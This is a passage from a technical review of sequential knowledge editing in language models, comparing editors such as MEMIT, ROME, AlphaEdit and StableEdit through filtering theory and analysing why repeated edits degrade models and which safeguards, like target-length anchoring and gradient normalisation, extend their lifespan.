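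Engineers call this *divergence*. It is "true" when the error grows without limit, as here, and "apparent" when the error levels off far above the stated error. Hagar (1973), in *Model Error Compensation Techniques for Linear Filtering*, describes divergence as perhaps the Kalman filter's greatest weakness. It usually comes from a wrong model of how the system moves, and can make the estimates "essentially worthless".

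Hagar compares remedies including giving older data less weight, limiting the filter's memory, scaling the gain and adding a fixed term to it. Hagar also developed a way to estimate the process noise during the run. In simulations of a rendezvous in Earth orbit and of tracking a solar-electric spacecraft, these techniques could counter the modelling errors, and estimating the noise was particularly effective.

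Process noise works because it stops P from shrinking to zero. If the filter in the rising-value example assumes random changes with a variance of 0.01 per step, P settles at about 0.1, and the estimate trails the true value by about 0.1 instead of 5.

### How much can a late edit still change?

A history-regularised editor's gain shrinks in the same way, but only in directions that earlier keys have used. So for a stream of different facts, how much the gain shrinks depends on how much their keys overlap.

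With its usual settings on GPT-2 XL, MEMIT closes roughly 30 per cent of the residual on the first edit to a typical key. If a history term is added and the edit keys are distributed like the Wikipedia keys, A grows by two-thirds after 10,000 edits, so a new edit closes about 20 per cent. After 100,000 edits, it closes about 5 per cent. Learning slows considerably but doesn't stop at any particular point.

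There is also a limit that holds however the keys are distributed. In the batch solution, let hᵢ be the share of a change in fact i's target that appears in the final output for its own key. Adding up these shares gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}h_i=\sum_{i=1}^{t}k_i^{\top}A_t^{-1}k_i=\operatorname{tr}\big(I-A_t^{-1}A_0\big)\le d_k$$

where d_k is the length of a key. In GPT-2 XL, d_k is 6,400, so the average share can't exceed 0.64 after 10,000 edits or 0.064 after 100,000. Llama-3-8B has longer keys, and its limit after 100,000 edits is 0.14. If the edit keys lay in only 1,000 directions, the limit would be 0.1 after just 10,000 edits in either model.

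The shrinking gain is therefore another result of the matrix's limited capacity. A forgetting factor could make room for new facts, but only by erasing some old ones. An edit with a low share doesn't always fail, because facts with similar keys and targets can reinforce each other.

The gain can shrink faster if RLSEdit's penalties grow during the run. Wang, Lyu and colleagues analyse penalties that increase in proportion to the number of edits, so that they keep pulling the solution towards the original model. But growing penalties also raise A in directions that no edit has used, so the gain for a key in such a direction shrinks towards zero. With fixed penalties, that key would keep its initial gain throughout the run.

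### Changing the same fact again

Shrinking gain is most harmful when a fact changes after several earlier edits. Suppose an editor with a negligible prior writes the target 0 for one key ten times, then writes 1. The batch solution is the average of all eleven targets, 1/11 or about 0.09. The output reaches 0.5 only after nine more edits with the new target.

In this situation, a history-agnostic editor has an advantage because it ignores earlier edits. With the same negligible prior, it would reach almost 1 on the first attempt. With the prior of MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and a typical key, it would reach about 0.30, while the history-regularised version would reach 0.075.

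The same averaging can happen even if nobody edits a fact twice, because different facts about one subject share a key. If an exact least-squares editor writes ten facts about Malaysia, it gives their key a single output that mixes the ten targets, and each target's share is at most a tenth on average.

If a new fact is known to replace an old one, the editor can remove the old key from A before making the edit. In Lai and Bernstein's framework, a filter may subtract any symmetric matrix as long as the remainder is positive definite. Subtracting the old key's outer product meets this condition if A₀ is positive definite, because A₀ and the keys of all the other edits remain. In the example, removing the ten old entries lets the eleventh edit end near 1. The editor needs to store the old key and the number of times it wrote that key, but not the old targets.

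Directional forgetting could do something similar without a record of which facts are being replaced. If φ is 0.1 along the current key, the example ends at 0.9. But the editor also discounts preserved knowledge and other edits that overlap with this key. Removing a known old key is more precise, and it is much less drastic than dropping the entire editing history, which badly damaged Llama-3 when Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried it with AlphaEdit.

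BetaEdit might handle repeated changes to the same fact especially poorly, because its refreshed projector blocks updates along directions that earlier edits used heavily. If most of a fact's key lies in those directions, a later edit to that fact can do little, even if its residual is large.

Success rates on CounterFact and zsRE are weak evidence about this problem because the runs usually write each fact only once. A more direct test would write one fact ten times, change it once, and compare the result with the same change made to a fresh model. Repeating the test with different numbers of earlier writes would show whether the output follows the predicted 1/(n+1).

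### Old edits do worse than new ones

When each fact appears once, least squares without forgetting gives every edit the same weight, so under filtering theory an edit's age shouldn't matter at the end of the run. If the gain had become too small, the newest edits should be failing.

RLSEdit shows neither pattern. Wang, Lyu and colleagues report cumulative averages after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, and subtracting these from one another gives approximate scores for separate parts of the stream, in per cent:

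| Position in the stream | Success | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 71.2 | 60.5 |
| 501–4,000 | 82.7 | 67.9 |
| 4,001–10,000 | 95.7 | 76.7 |

The last 6,000 edits worked very well by this measure, so the editor had not stopped learning. However, CounterFact's test of success is loose, so new edits could have been gradually getting weaker and still passed.

AlphaEdit also retained its oldest edits worst. Wang, Sun and colleagues made 8,000 single edits to Llama-3-8B and tested the earliest ones separately. Each figure below is the average of success and generality, in per cent, and the strict test requires the new answer to be the model's top prediction:

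| Test | Earliest facts, before editing | All facts, before editing | Earliest facts, after editing | All facts, after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 38.3 | 36.2 | 9.1 | 15.4 |
| CounterFact | 8.7 | 8.2 | 47.4 | 69.7 |
| CounterFact, strict | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 8.3 |

The earliest facts were no harder for the original model, so their difficulty doesn't explain the gap. On the strict test, the edited model did barely better on them than the unedited one, which suggests that almost none of those edits survived. The looser CounterFact score of 47.4 is close to what noise would produce, so it isn't evidence that more of them did.

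Whether an editor's design discounts old edits doesn't determine how well it retains them. In the same experiment, RLEdit, the trained editor on which HiEdit builds, scored 70.7 per cent on the earliest zsRE facts and 80.5 per cent overall, a relative loss of 12 per cent. AlphaEdit's relative loss was 41 per cent, even though its formula gives all edits equal weight.

New edits can also fail for reasons unrelated to the gain. After GPT-J collapsed under ROME, new edits began to fail along with the old ones. ROME's formula has no term for earlier edits, so they can't have reduced its gain through the Gram matrix. The failures must have come from the damaged weights or from the keys and targets that the damaged model produced.

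Because RLSEdit and AlphaEdit both change five layers of Llama-3, outdated keys in the higher layers could explain why old edits fade. Old targets can also go out of date. A target at layer 4 produces the right answer only together with the layers above it, and later edits change layers 5 to 8. The model could therefore still give the wrong answer even if layer 4 returned exactly the right vector for an old fact.

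An experiment that edits only one layer would remove both effects. If old facts then did as well as new ones, changes between layers would be the likely cause of the gap. If the gap remained, rounding error would be a stronger candidate, because the oldest facts have been exposed to the largest number of inaccurate updates.

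## Why does damage accelerate once it has begun?

The most likely reason is a feedback loop. Most editors compute the keys and targets for each edit from the model they are changing, so earlier damage can affect later edits. As the weights grow, the target vector for the next edit tends to get longer, which makes the next update larger, and steady growth becomes exponential. Ordinary recursive least squares avoids this loop because its keys and targets come from outside the filter, so a bad estimate can't corrupt later measurements.

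There is fairly good evidence that targets lengthen, but experiments give conflicting results on how much harm comes from computing them on an edited model. Some of the apparent acceleration has other causes. A single faulty edit can break a model, and interference between edits can build up unnoticed until many answers change at once.

### How larger weights produce larger updates

Suppose each edit adds a gain g times a residual to a single weight w. The residual either has a fixed size C or is a fixed fraction ρ of the current weight:

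$$w_t=w_{t-1}+gC\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;w_t=w_0+gCt$$

$$w_t=w_{t-1}+g\rho\,w_{t-1}\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;w_t=(1+g\rho)^t\,w_0$$

Suppose w₀ is 1 and gC and gρ are both 0.001. After 300 edits the two weights are 1.30 and 1.35, which would be hard to tell apart in practice. After 5,000 they are 6 and 148, and after 10,000 they are 11 and about 22,000. The second weight grows by 0.1% at every edit, so its growth becomes obvious without any change in the percentage rate.

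The linear drift bound for history-agnostic editors assumes that residuals stay bounded. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their constants can grow with the weights near collapse. Larger weights then produce larger residuals, which enlarge the next update, and growth can become exponential. A history term slows this feedback but doesn't remove it. In their one-weight example, the history-regularised gain at edit t is 1/(t+1). If the residual always equals the current weight, the weight after edit t is (t+2)/2 times its starting value, which is linear growth, whereas a constant residual would give logarithmic growth. In directions that earlier edits haven't used, the gain doesn't shrink, and growth could stay exponential. This is an inference from the formulas, not a proven result about real editors.

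Residuals might grow with the weights because of how a transformer is structured. The output of W is added to the hidden state, a running sum to which every layer contributes. Later layers rescale this vector to a standard length before using it, so its direction matters more than its length. If the hidden state has length 10, a perpendicular correction of length 10 turns it by 45 degrees. If earlier edits have stretched it to length 20, the same correction turns it by only 27 degrees, and a 45-degree turn needs a correction of length 20.

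The same rescaling should keep the length of keys bounded however long the hidden state becomes, because each key comes from passing a rescaled vector through a matrix the editor doesn't change. Liu and colleagues allow for growth in both keys and residuals, but growth in the residuals seems more likely. Both arguments are inferences from the architecture.

They fit the measurements in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, which calls the loop "norm-feedback instability". For an edit that fits its target exactly, with all directions in key space weighted equally, the paper derives

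$$\|W_n\|_F^2=\|W_{n-1}\|_F^2+\frac{\|v_n\|^2-\|W_{n-1}k_n\|^2}{\|k_n\|^2}$$

The norm rises only if the target is longer than the output it replaces. The researchers found that the squared lengths of both rose roughly in a straight line with the squared norm of the weights, and that the line for targets was steeper. Key lengths stayed about constant. If the two slopes are s_new and s_old, and K is the typical value of 1/‖k‖², each edit multiplies the expected squared norm by about

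$$R=1+K(s_{\text{new}}-s_{\text{old}})$$

and adds a constant. Since R is above 1, growth is exponential. In MEMIT runs on Llama-3 and GPT-J, the logarithm of the norm did rise along a nearly straight line. The researchers replaced C with the identity matrix in this part of the work, however, so standard MEMIT might follow the line less closely.

Targets and weights grow together, so changing one of them is a better test of which causes the other to grow than observing both. The researchers rescaled every target to a typical length measured on the original model, which removes s_new from the formula and brings the multiplier below 1. Rescaling raised average editing success across their long runs from 51.9 to 89.3 per cent. It also shortens overfitted targets, so breaking the loop may not account for the whole improvement.

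Ordinary MEMIT also changed the hidden vectors for 1,000 factual prompts that were not among the edits. After 100 edits, these vectors had moved from their original positions and spread out, and the change was much larger after 500. With rescaled targets, they stayed close to their original positions.

The norm doesn't always rise smoothly. Liu and colleagues saw large falls between single edits in their history-agnostic runs. The equation allows this because once the matrix returns a very long output for some key, replacing that output with a shorter target reduces the norm. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025), however, reports that the norm increased at every edit with both MEMIT and AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B, reaching more than 10 times its original value with MEMIT and twice with AlphaEdit.

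### When one edit does the damage

Early experiments with ROME mixed this gradual growth with the coding error behind many of its disabling edits. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the original program computed

$$\Delta=(v-Wk^{\circ})\,\frac{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k^{\circ}}$$

Here k is the key averaged over several random contexts, and k° is the key for the original prompt alone. The published formula uses k throughout.

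Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, measured both parts of the fraction. On GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for facts that broke the model and 9.60 for ordinary facts. The numerator's size averaged 169 for the harmful facts and 80 for the others. Dividing these averages suggests that the harmful updates were roughly 500 times as large. One such edit could raise the model's perplexity from 69 to about 26,000. With the averaged key in every position, perplexity never rose above 71.

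Nearly all the harmful facts for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had a one-word subject at the start of the prompt. The first token can't draw on earlier text, and in these models its internal vectors differ greatly from those of later tokens. The averaged key comes from prompts with other text before the subject, so it lacks this peculiarity. Llama-3 and Mistral avoid the problem because their tokenisers put a special marker before the text. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, these models collapsed too.

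Using the same key throughout prevented collapse, but only 5 per cent of these edits succeeded on GPT-2 XL, because the test prompt still began with the subject and so produced the unusual key. Adding random text before the test prompt raised success to 100 per cent.

The correction made a large difference to long runs. After 5,000 sequential CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the original program had 62.4 per cent success and 52.1 per cent locality, neither far above what noise would produce. The corrected version, r-ROME, had 97.9 per cent success and 59.5 per cent locality. Other groups then adopted the correction, but Jung and colleagues' zsRE run showed that it didn't make ROME safe for long streams of edits.

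Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that general abilities still decline with r-ROME and that the updates get larger during a run. The growing updates are evidence for the loop. ROME edits one layer with a fixed C, so a typical key has the same gain throughout the run, and the growth must come from larger residuals.

### Should targets come from the original model?

Jiang and colleagues designed NSE (Neuron-level Sequential Editing) partly to prevent this. They had noticed that models deteriorated over many rounds when the search for targets ran on the edited weights. NSE therefore runs the search on the original weights, which they call weights rewinding. It also adds the keys from each batch to the Gram matrix, updates only the most active hidden units, and repeats the update for facts that haven't reached their targets.

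They made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, with and without rewinding. The first three scores in Jiang and colleagues' comparison are per cent, and the last is generation entropy:

| Model | Weights used for targets | Success | Generality | Locality | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 96.1 | 78.4 | 87.7 | 633 |
| Llama-3-8B | Edited | 98.9 | 91.2 | 76.6 | 626 |
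| GPT-2 XL | Original | 96.8 | 87.7 | 72.1 | 623 |
| GPT-2 XL | Edited | 96.9 | 90.1 | 61.7 | 531 |
| GPT-J | Original | 99.6 | 91.9 | 79.0 | 620 |
| GPT-J | Edited | 99.7 | 95.0 | 74.0 | 615 |

Computing targets from the edited weights made the edits slightly more successful and helped them carry over to reworded prompts, but it also changed more neighbouring facts. Only GPT-2 XL lost much fluency, so calling rewinding a cure for "model failure" is too strong for the other two models.

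The history term is the most likely source of NSE's advantage over MEMIT. Rewinding can't explain most of the advantage, because NSE still did far better without it in the same test on Llama-3, where MEMIT had 65.7 per cent success and an entropy of 437. Removing either the selection of hidden units or the repeated updates changed NSE's scores by less than three points.

NSE also skips any fact whose target is too far from the current output, with a limit of 50 on the squared distance for Llama-3. If this limit also applied in the runs without rewinding, it would have prevented the largest residuals, so the test may understate the harm from recomputed targets. The loop also had little time to develop in only 20 updates.

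Liu and colleagues gave it far more time and got a better result with recomputed targets. They made 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B using MEMIT's method of spreading changes over several layers. They kept the full Gram matrix and rebuilt the weights from the original ones after each edit. The scores are per cent:

| Editor | Weights used for targets | CounterFact success | CounterFact locality | zsRE success | zsRE locality |
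|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Original | 92.1 | 8.5 | 91.3 | 36.9 |
| Sequential | Original | 89.7 | 9.0 | 88.8 | 37.4 |
| Sequential | Edited | 93.8 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 37.8 |

The two studies agree more than they seem to. In both, using targets from the edited model raises success and, on CounterFact, lowers locality. Locality falls less in the second study, but its locality test requires an exact top prediction, and a score of 9 per cent leaves little room to fall.

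Still, 10,000 updates with recomputed targets didn't cause a collapse, so recomputing targets is not enough to start the runaway growth. The loop also depends on the weights growing quickly. A full Gram matrix probably prevented that here, although Liu and colleagues give no weight norms for this comparison. A more direct test would run both kinds of target with a history-agnostic editor and record the length of every residual.

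### Changes to lower layers reach the higher ones

The same experiment measures how much outdated keys reduce editing success. With targets from the original model, the sequential editor scored 2.4 points lower than the batch editor in success on CounterFact and 2.5 points lower on zsRE. Liu and colleagues attribute this to keys and residuals that go out of date as the lower layers change. The batch editor avoids this problem because it finishes layer 4 before computing any keys for layer 5.

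A loss of about 2.5 points is modest, and recomputing the targets more than made up for it, presumably because each new target accounted for the lower layers' current outputs. But these runs used an editor designed to limit drift. The loss could have been much larger if the lower layers had moved further.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, examined how edits change hidden vectors. They split the vectors into perpendicular directions and divided the shift in each direction by its normal variation:

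$$R_j=\frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_j|}{\sigma_j}$$

Here c_j is the shift along direction j, σ_j is that direction's singular value, and n is the number of text samples. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the singular values range from 4,922 down to 0.0000385. Relative to normal variation, a shift of the same size is therefore more than 100 million times larger in the weakest direction than in the strongest.

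After 1,000 sequential MEMIT edits, the largest relative changes were in weak directions. Even one edit often changed many of them by more than their normal variation. The strongest directions stayed fairly stable early in a run, while the weak ones deteriorated quickly. Ren and colleagues point out that relative change measures a direction's fragility, not its importance. If later layers ignore a direction, even a very large relative change in it may do no harm.

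Weak directions, which the original keys hardly used, could affect the editor even when they don't matter to the model. MEMIT measures C once, on the original model, and its gain is largest along these directions. Suppose a change in a lower layer gives a key a new component of 0.1 in a direction where A is only 0.01. This adds 0.1²/0.01 = 1 to s, the measure of how unusual the key is. For a typical GPT-2 XL key, s rises from 0.43 to 1.43, and the gain acquires a new component of about 4 in that direction. A small change in one layer could thus cause a much larger weight change in the next. No experiment here has isolated this effect, but through it, changes in the direction of keys could add to the loop even if the keys' length stays bounded.

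### Interference that crosses a threshold

Answers can also fail suddenly when interference has been building up steadily. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, measured how much other edits disturb the output for an edited fact. With r for residuals and g for gains, they define the noise on edit e as

$$\text{noise}_e=\Big\|\sum_i r_i\,(g_i^{\top}k_e)\Big\|^2-\big\|r_e\,(g_e^{\top}k_e)\big\|^2$$

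The noise affecting a fact depends on how strongly its key overlaps with the gains of other edits and how closely the residuals align. As CounterFact edits accumulated on GPT-2 XL and Llama-3-8B, success fell slowly at first, then steeply once the average noise passed a certain level. MEMIT's noise on Llama-3 was too high to plot on the same graph as AlphaEdit's.

Steadily growing interference can cause an abrupt loss of facts, even without feedback. Edits with overlapping keys would interfere even if every target had been fixed in advance. The loss can be abrupt because the model chooses the most probable token, so interference has no visible effect until it exceeds that token's lead. Suppose the right answer leads a rival by 10 units, and interference changes that lead by a normally distributed amount with mean zero. If the standard deviation is 2.5, about 3 answers in 100,000 change, compared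 with 2.3 per cent at 5 and 16 per cent at 10.

The definition also counts some helpful changes as noise. Suppose the original output is 1 unit short of its target, earlier edits happen to move it 0.4 units closer, and the new edit moves it the remaining 0.6. The output is then exactly right, but the noise is 1² − 0.6² = 0.64.

Cao and colleagues then tried to reduce interference directly. Their editor, DeltaEdit, uses AlphaEdit's gain but constrains the search for a residual. When earlier edits have shifted the output for a key by more than a moving threshold, the new residual must be nearly perpendicular to the main directions of those earlier changes. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, DeltaEdit succeeded on 93.9 per cent of the strict test, compared with 77.1 per cent for AlphaEdit. Locality was 34.2 per cent for DeltaEdit and 17.6 per cent for AlphaEdit.

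The two editors had nearly equal success rates on zsRE, at 94.9 and 94.5 per cent. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of answers in zsRE, which makes residuals less likely to overlap. On GPT-2 XL, DeltaEdit raised CounterFact success from 85.9 to 93.8 per cent although it reduced noise only modestly, so their measure of noise may not capture everything behind the improvement. The experiment is good evidence that overlapping residuals do damage, but it doesn't test whether residuals get longer as the weights grow.

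### A closer relative among filters?

Two failures from nonlinear filtering and control resemble this feedback more closely than anything in ordinary recursive least squares does. The comparisons below are inferences and don't come from the editing studies above.

The *extended Kalman filter* handles measurements that depend nonlinearly on the hidden state. At each step, it approximates this relationship with the tangent line at the current estimate. If the estimate is poor, the tangent has the wrong slope and the correction can go wrong, so the filter may take the next tangent at an even worse point. Its covariance matrix keeps shrinking as though every approximation were accurate, so its calculated uncertainty falls even when the estimate is bad.

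Outdated keys in a multi-layer editor are much like those old lines. Each key was correct for the weights at the time, but it still counts in the Gram matrix after the lower layers have changed. The analogy fits the growth of targets less well. An extended Kalman filter still receives external measurements that can correct its estimate, whereas an editor that searches on the edited model derives its targets partly from its own earlier errors.

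Adaptive control is closer in this respect. An adaptive controller estimates how a machine responds while steering it, so its estimates affect the data it learns from next. In the 1980s, control engineers studied a failure of such systems called *bursting*. While the machine runs smoothly, its signals carry little information, and the estimates can drift without anyone noticing. Eventually they become bad enough to make the system unstable, and its output swings wildly. The swings carry plenty of information, so the estimates improve and the machine settles down until the next burst.

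Edited models drift in a similar way, with new edits still succeeding while damage builds up in places that the edits don't test. But a collapsed model has no comparable way to recover, because standard editors don't measure errors on ordinary text or use them to correct the weights. Repeated MEMIT even preserves the damage, because its preservation term compares new outputs with those of the current matrix, including whatever earlier edits have broken. Liu and colleagues recorded swings in weight norm that look a little like bursts, but a drop in the norm doesn't restore the original weights.

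The parallels with adaptive control and the extended Kalman filter give different predictions about which inputs matter. Researchers could test them with two runs, one that recomputes the targets on the edited model and refreshes all the stored keys, and one that keeps the targets fixed and lets the keys go out of date. Adaptive control would be the better guide if the first run collapsed sooner, and the extended Kalman filter would be if the second did.

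## Which safeguards extend the number of edits a model survives?

The most effective safeguards control what goes into an update, such as the length of the target or the scale of the gradient. An editor that fixed the length of every target made about 20,000 single edits without a clear decline. Editors that rescale gradients using running statistics have made up to two million edits in batches of 100. Corrections that trim an update after the editor computes it delayed collapse by only a few hundred single edits.

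Most of these methods act on the feedback between weights and targets, which ordinary recursive least squares doesn't have. They can replace batch-equivalent editing or be used alongside it. None of them corrects rounding error, which requires more numerically stable recursions.

### Stopping the target search early

Gupta and colleagues built ENCORE after noticing that edited models assign far too high a probability to edited facts. An unedited Llama-3-8B assigns an average probability of 0.49 to the facts it can recall. Facts written with EMMET get 0.99, and those written with AlphaEdit get 0.75. The researchers suspected that this overfitting damages the model's other abilities.

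ENCORE stops the gradient search for a target early, as soon as the new answer is the most probable next token when the prompt follows each of several random pieces of text. Further steps would only raise the probability of an answer that the model already gives.

These are the results for Llama-3-8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, without ENCORE's other safeguard. Success and locality are per cent:

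| Editor | Target search | Success | Locality | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Full | 49.7 | 51.3 | 373 |
| MEMIT | Stopped early | 65.8 | 50.3 | 561 |
| AlphaEdit | Full | 72.7 | 52.9 | 466 |
| AlphaEdit | Stopped early | 88.4 | 56.5 | 565 |
| EMMET | Full | 85.0 | 49.1 | 567 |
| EMMET | Stopped early | 93.0 | 55.7 | 565 |

Early stopping rescued many edits and restored much of the fluency that MEMIT and AlphaEdit had lost, but it did little to preserve neighbouring facts. Locality stayed close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

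AlphaEdit with early stopping comes close to RLSEdit's success rate for the same model, dataset, batch size and number of updates, but produces less varied text.

Stopping early also makes editing faster, but it can leave some edits too weak. With MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, the average probability of an edited fact fell from 0.65 to 0.14, below the 0.39 that the unedited model gives to facts it knows. This is probably because the search stops once the *full* target produces the right answer, but MEMIT's update then goes only part of the way to that target. CounterFact's loose test could still count such an edit as a success.

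Adaptive control has a similar safeguard called a *dead zone*, in which the controller stops adjusting its estimates once the error is small enough. This prevents noise from changing the estimates when there is nothing useful left to learn.

### Penalising the norm

ENCORE's other safeguard is a Frobenius-norm penalty in the least-squares objective, which limits the growth of the edited weights. Gupta and colleagues call this growth "importance hacking". A larger weight matrix produces output vectors with larger norms, which helps its edits succeed but also reduces the influence of information from other layers.

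The solution keeps its closed form. With a weight of ν on the squared size of the change, it becomes

$$\Delta=R\,K_1^{\top}\big(\lambda K_0K_0^{\top}+K_1K_1^{\top}+\nu I\big)^{-1}$$

The extra term is a ridge penalty, like the one in RLSEdit. How well it limits drift depends on whether it penalizes change since the previous edit or since the original weights. In an example with a single weight, A₀ and every key equal 1, ν is 0.1, and each new target lies a distance C beyond the current output. If the penalty applies to the change since the previous edit, the weight moves by C/2.1 each time and drifts by about 4,760C after 10,000 edits, compared with 5,000C without the ridge. If it applies to the total change since the original weights, the drift levels off at C/ν, or 10C.

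Engineers call a constant pull of this kind *leakage* and use it to stop the slow drift that leads to bursting in adaptive controllers. But the pull also weakens every correct edit.

Together, the two safeguards let ENCORE make 10,000 edits while keeping the original model's performance on general tasks. On Llama-3-8B, ENCORE was 61 per cent faster than MEMIT and 64 per cent faster than AlphaEdit.

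### Fixing the length of the target

The rescaling in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* is a simpler way to break the loop. The editor gives every target the same length τ, which is the root-mean-square length of the targets from trial edits on the original model:

$$v\;\leftarrow\;\tau\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Many editors already limit how far the search can move a target from the current output, but this doesn't stop the loop if the limit grows with the output. For example, suppose a correction can be up to 0.75 times as long as the current output and is at right angles to it. Each edit can make the output up to 1.25 times as long, so ten such edits to the same key could make it 9.3 times as long. With a fixed τ, the output would have the same length after every edit.

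Under the same assumptions as before, the paper's formula for the growth of the norm also shows where growth should stop. If the squared length of the output being replaced averages s_old‖W‖² + b_old, the squared norm of the weights approaches

$$\frac{\tau^2-b_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{old}}}$$

At that point, old outputs are on average as long as the targets that replace them, so an edit is as likely to shrink the matrix as to enlarge it.

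The researchers then edited in all 19,086 facts from zsRE and, separately, 20,877 from CounterFact, one at a time. Anchoring was the only method they tested that showed no clear degradation. With anchoring, editors made on average more than four times as many edits before their performance declined.

The rescaling takes one line of code and almost no time, but it sets every target to the same length, τ. This shortens targets that need to be longer and lengthens those that would have worked below τ. In CounterFact tests on Llama-3-8B, locality still fell from 89.8 to 60.4 per cent, so a stable norm doesn't ensure that edits leave neighbouring facts unchanged.

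The closest relative in filtering is a robust filter that limits the influence of an implausibly large measurement.

*LyapLock* (2025) instead adjusts the weight on preserved knowledge during the run. It sets a budget for the average damage to preserved outputs and keeps a running total of any overspending. In the standard version of this technique, with damage eₜ at edit t and a budget of ε per edit, the total is

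$$Q_{t+1}=\max(Q_t+e_t-\varepsilon,\;0)$$

LyapLock keeps a running total, Q, of the damage above a per-edit budget, and makes updates more cautious as Q grows. If every edit did 1.5 units of damage against a budget of 1, Q would reach 10 after 20 edits. LyapLock reports more than 10,000 sequential edits and an average gain in editing success of 11.89 per cent over earlier methods. The budget controls long-run drift only if damage is measured against the original model. If it were measured against the model just before each edit, many small losses could stay within budget and still add up to a large one.

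### Trimming updates afterwards

A second family of safeguards alters the weight change after the editor computes it. RECT, from Gu and colleagues' 2024 study of lost general abilities, sets the smallest entries of the change to zero. AdaEdit, by Li and Chu (2025), removes the components with the smallest singular values. PRUNE compresses the largest singular values.

SPHERE, from *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2026), treats each row of W as a point on a sphere. Its developers found that editing failed when the spacing of these points changed sharply. SPHERE therefore keeps updates away from the strongest directions of the original weights, which are the columns of U:

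$$\Delta\;\to\;\Delta\,(I-UU^{\top})$$

AlphaEdit's projector looks similar but protects the directions that preserved *keys* use most. SPHERE protects the directions to which the *weights* respond most strongly.

All of these corrections can make an edit less accurate. Suppose the key is (3, 1) and all directions count equally, so the change to one row of W is proportional to (3, 1). Removing the smaller entry of that change loses only one-tenth of the intended change in the output. With a key of (1, 1), removing either entry would lose half.

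In Liu and colleagues' single-edit test, PRUNE delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits, and RECT, AdaEdit and SPHERE had much the same effect. When the researchers kept AlphaEdit's history term, stronger corrections improved locality but made edits less successful, and the overall gain was still marginal.

A short delay is roughly what smaller steps should produce. If a correction halves every update, drift that grows by a fixed amount or percentage per edit takes about twice as long to reach a given size, so an editor that would have failed after 300 edits lasts about 600. An editor that already lasts thousands of edits should likewise gain thousands more, but this didn't happen. The loss of accuracy may have cancelled much of the benefit.

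SPHERE did much better in its developers' tests, beating the best competing method by an average of 16.41 per cent in editing performance on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a method can score higher at one point in a run without greatly delaying the eventual collapse. Differences in batch size and the underlying editor could also matter.

The test may also be flawed. In their appendix, Liu and colleagues describe building the projector from the directions with the *smallest* singular values and then removing those directions, which is the reverse of SPHERE's approach. This may be only an error in the description, but if they ran the experiment this way, the result provides little evidence about SPHERE.

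### Lifelong normalisation

UltraEdit, RLEdit and StableEdit belong to a third family. They calculate a single gradient q instead of searching for a target vector. This gradient gives the direction in which W's output should change to make the new answer more likely. The methods then rescale q using statistics from all the edits so far, a step that *More Edits, More Stable* calls *lifelong normalisation*.

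For each new batch of n edits with average gradient q̄, the editor first updates its running mean:

$$m_t=m_{t-1}+\frac{n}{N_t}\,(\bar q_t-m_{t-1})$$

Here N_t is the number of edits so far, including the new batch. The editor updates the variance of each entry in a similar way. UltraEdit subtracts the mean from q and divides each entry by its standard deviation. RLEdit passes the normalised gradients through a trained network as well. StableEdit, which the same paper introduces, uses the full covariance matrix Σ̂, so it also accounts for entries that tend to vary together:

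$$\tilde q=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(q-m)$$

This operation is called *whitening*. The weight change then comes from a least-squares problem with a ridge:

$$\Delta=-\gamma\,\tilde Q\,K^{\top}(KK^{\top}+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

The columns of Q̃ are the normalised gradients, K holds the keys of the current batch, and γ sets the step size. The full formula also multiplies each gradient by a factor that depends on its key, but removing this factor changed the scores by only 0.47 points on average.

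The matrix in brackets contains neither preserved keys nor keys from earlier edits, so in that respect these editors are history-agnostic, like repeated MEMIT. They keep a summary of the gradients from earlier edits, whereas AlphaEdit keeps a record of the keys.

In filtering terms, the running mean resembles an estimate of a sensor's bias, and the covariance an estimate of its noise. Hagar's method of estimating process noise during a run is related to this approach.

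These editors are much faster because they skip the target search. On Llama-3-8B, an edit takes 0.07 seconds with UltraEdit, 0.10 with StableEdit and 0.22 with RLEdit, compared with 6.02 with AlphaEdit.

### The claimed feedback loop

According to *More Edits, More Stable*, normalisation creates a feedback loop that helps the model. More edits give better estimates of the mean and covariance, which keep updates moderate in size and nearly perpendicular to each other. These updates change the model slowly, so the estimates stay accurate.

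Subtracting the mean could greatly reduce drift in the weights, because a small component shared by all the updates can cause most of it. For example, suppose 10,000 updates each have an individual part of length 1 and a shared part of length 0.1. If the individual parts are mutually perpendicular, together they move the weights by 100. The shared parts all point the same way, so together they move the weights by 1,000.

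As this part of the theory predicts, consecutive updates on GPT-J were nearly perpendicular with normalisation and far from perpendicular without it. However, total drift can keep growing even if each update is limited in size and the updates are perpendicular.

The main ablation is less convincing. The researchers edited Mistral-7B with about 20,000 real-world facts from WikiBigEdit, in batches of 100, and removed one component of StableEdit at a time. The scores are per cent:

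| Version | Success | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full StableEdit | 78.9 | 72.6 | 47.4 |
| Without warm-up edits | 77.0 | 71.1 | 46.8 |
| Without full whitening | 75.1 | 69.6 | 45.5 |
| Without normalisation | 39.1 | 38.2 | 41.6 |
| Unedited model | 39.1 | 38.2 | 41.6 |

The paper describes the result without normalisation as a dramatic collapse, but the scores are the same as the unedited model's. The model was still intact but had learned almost nothing, because the updates were too small.

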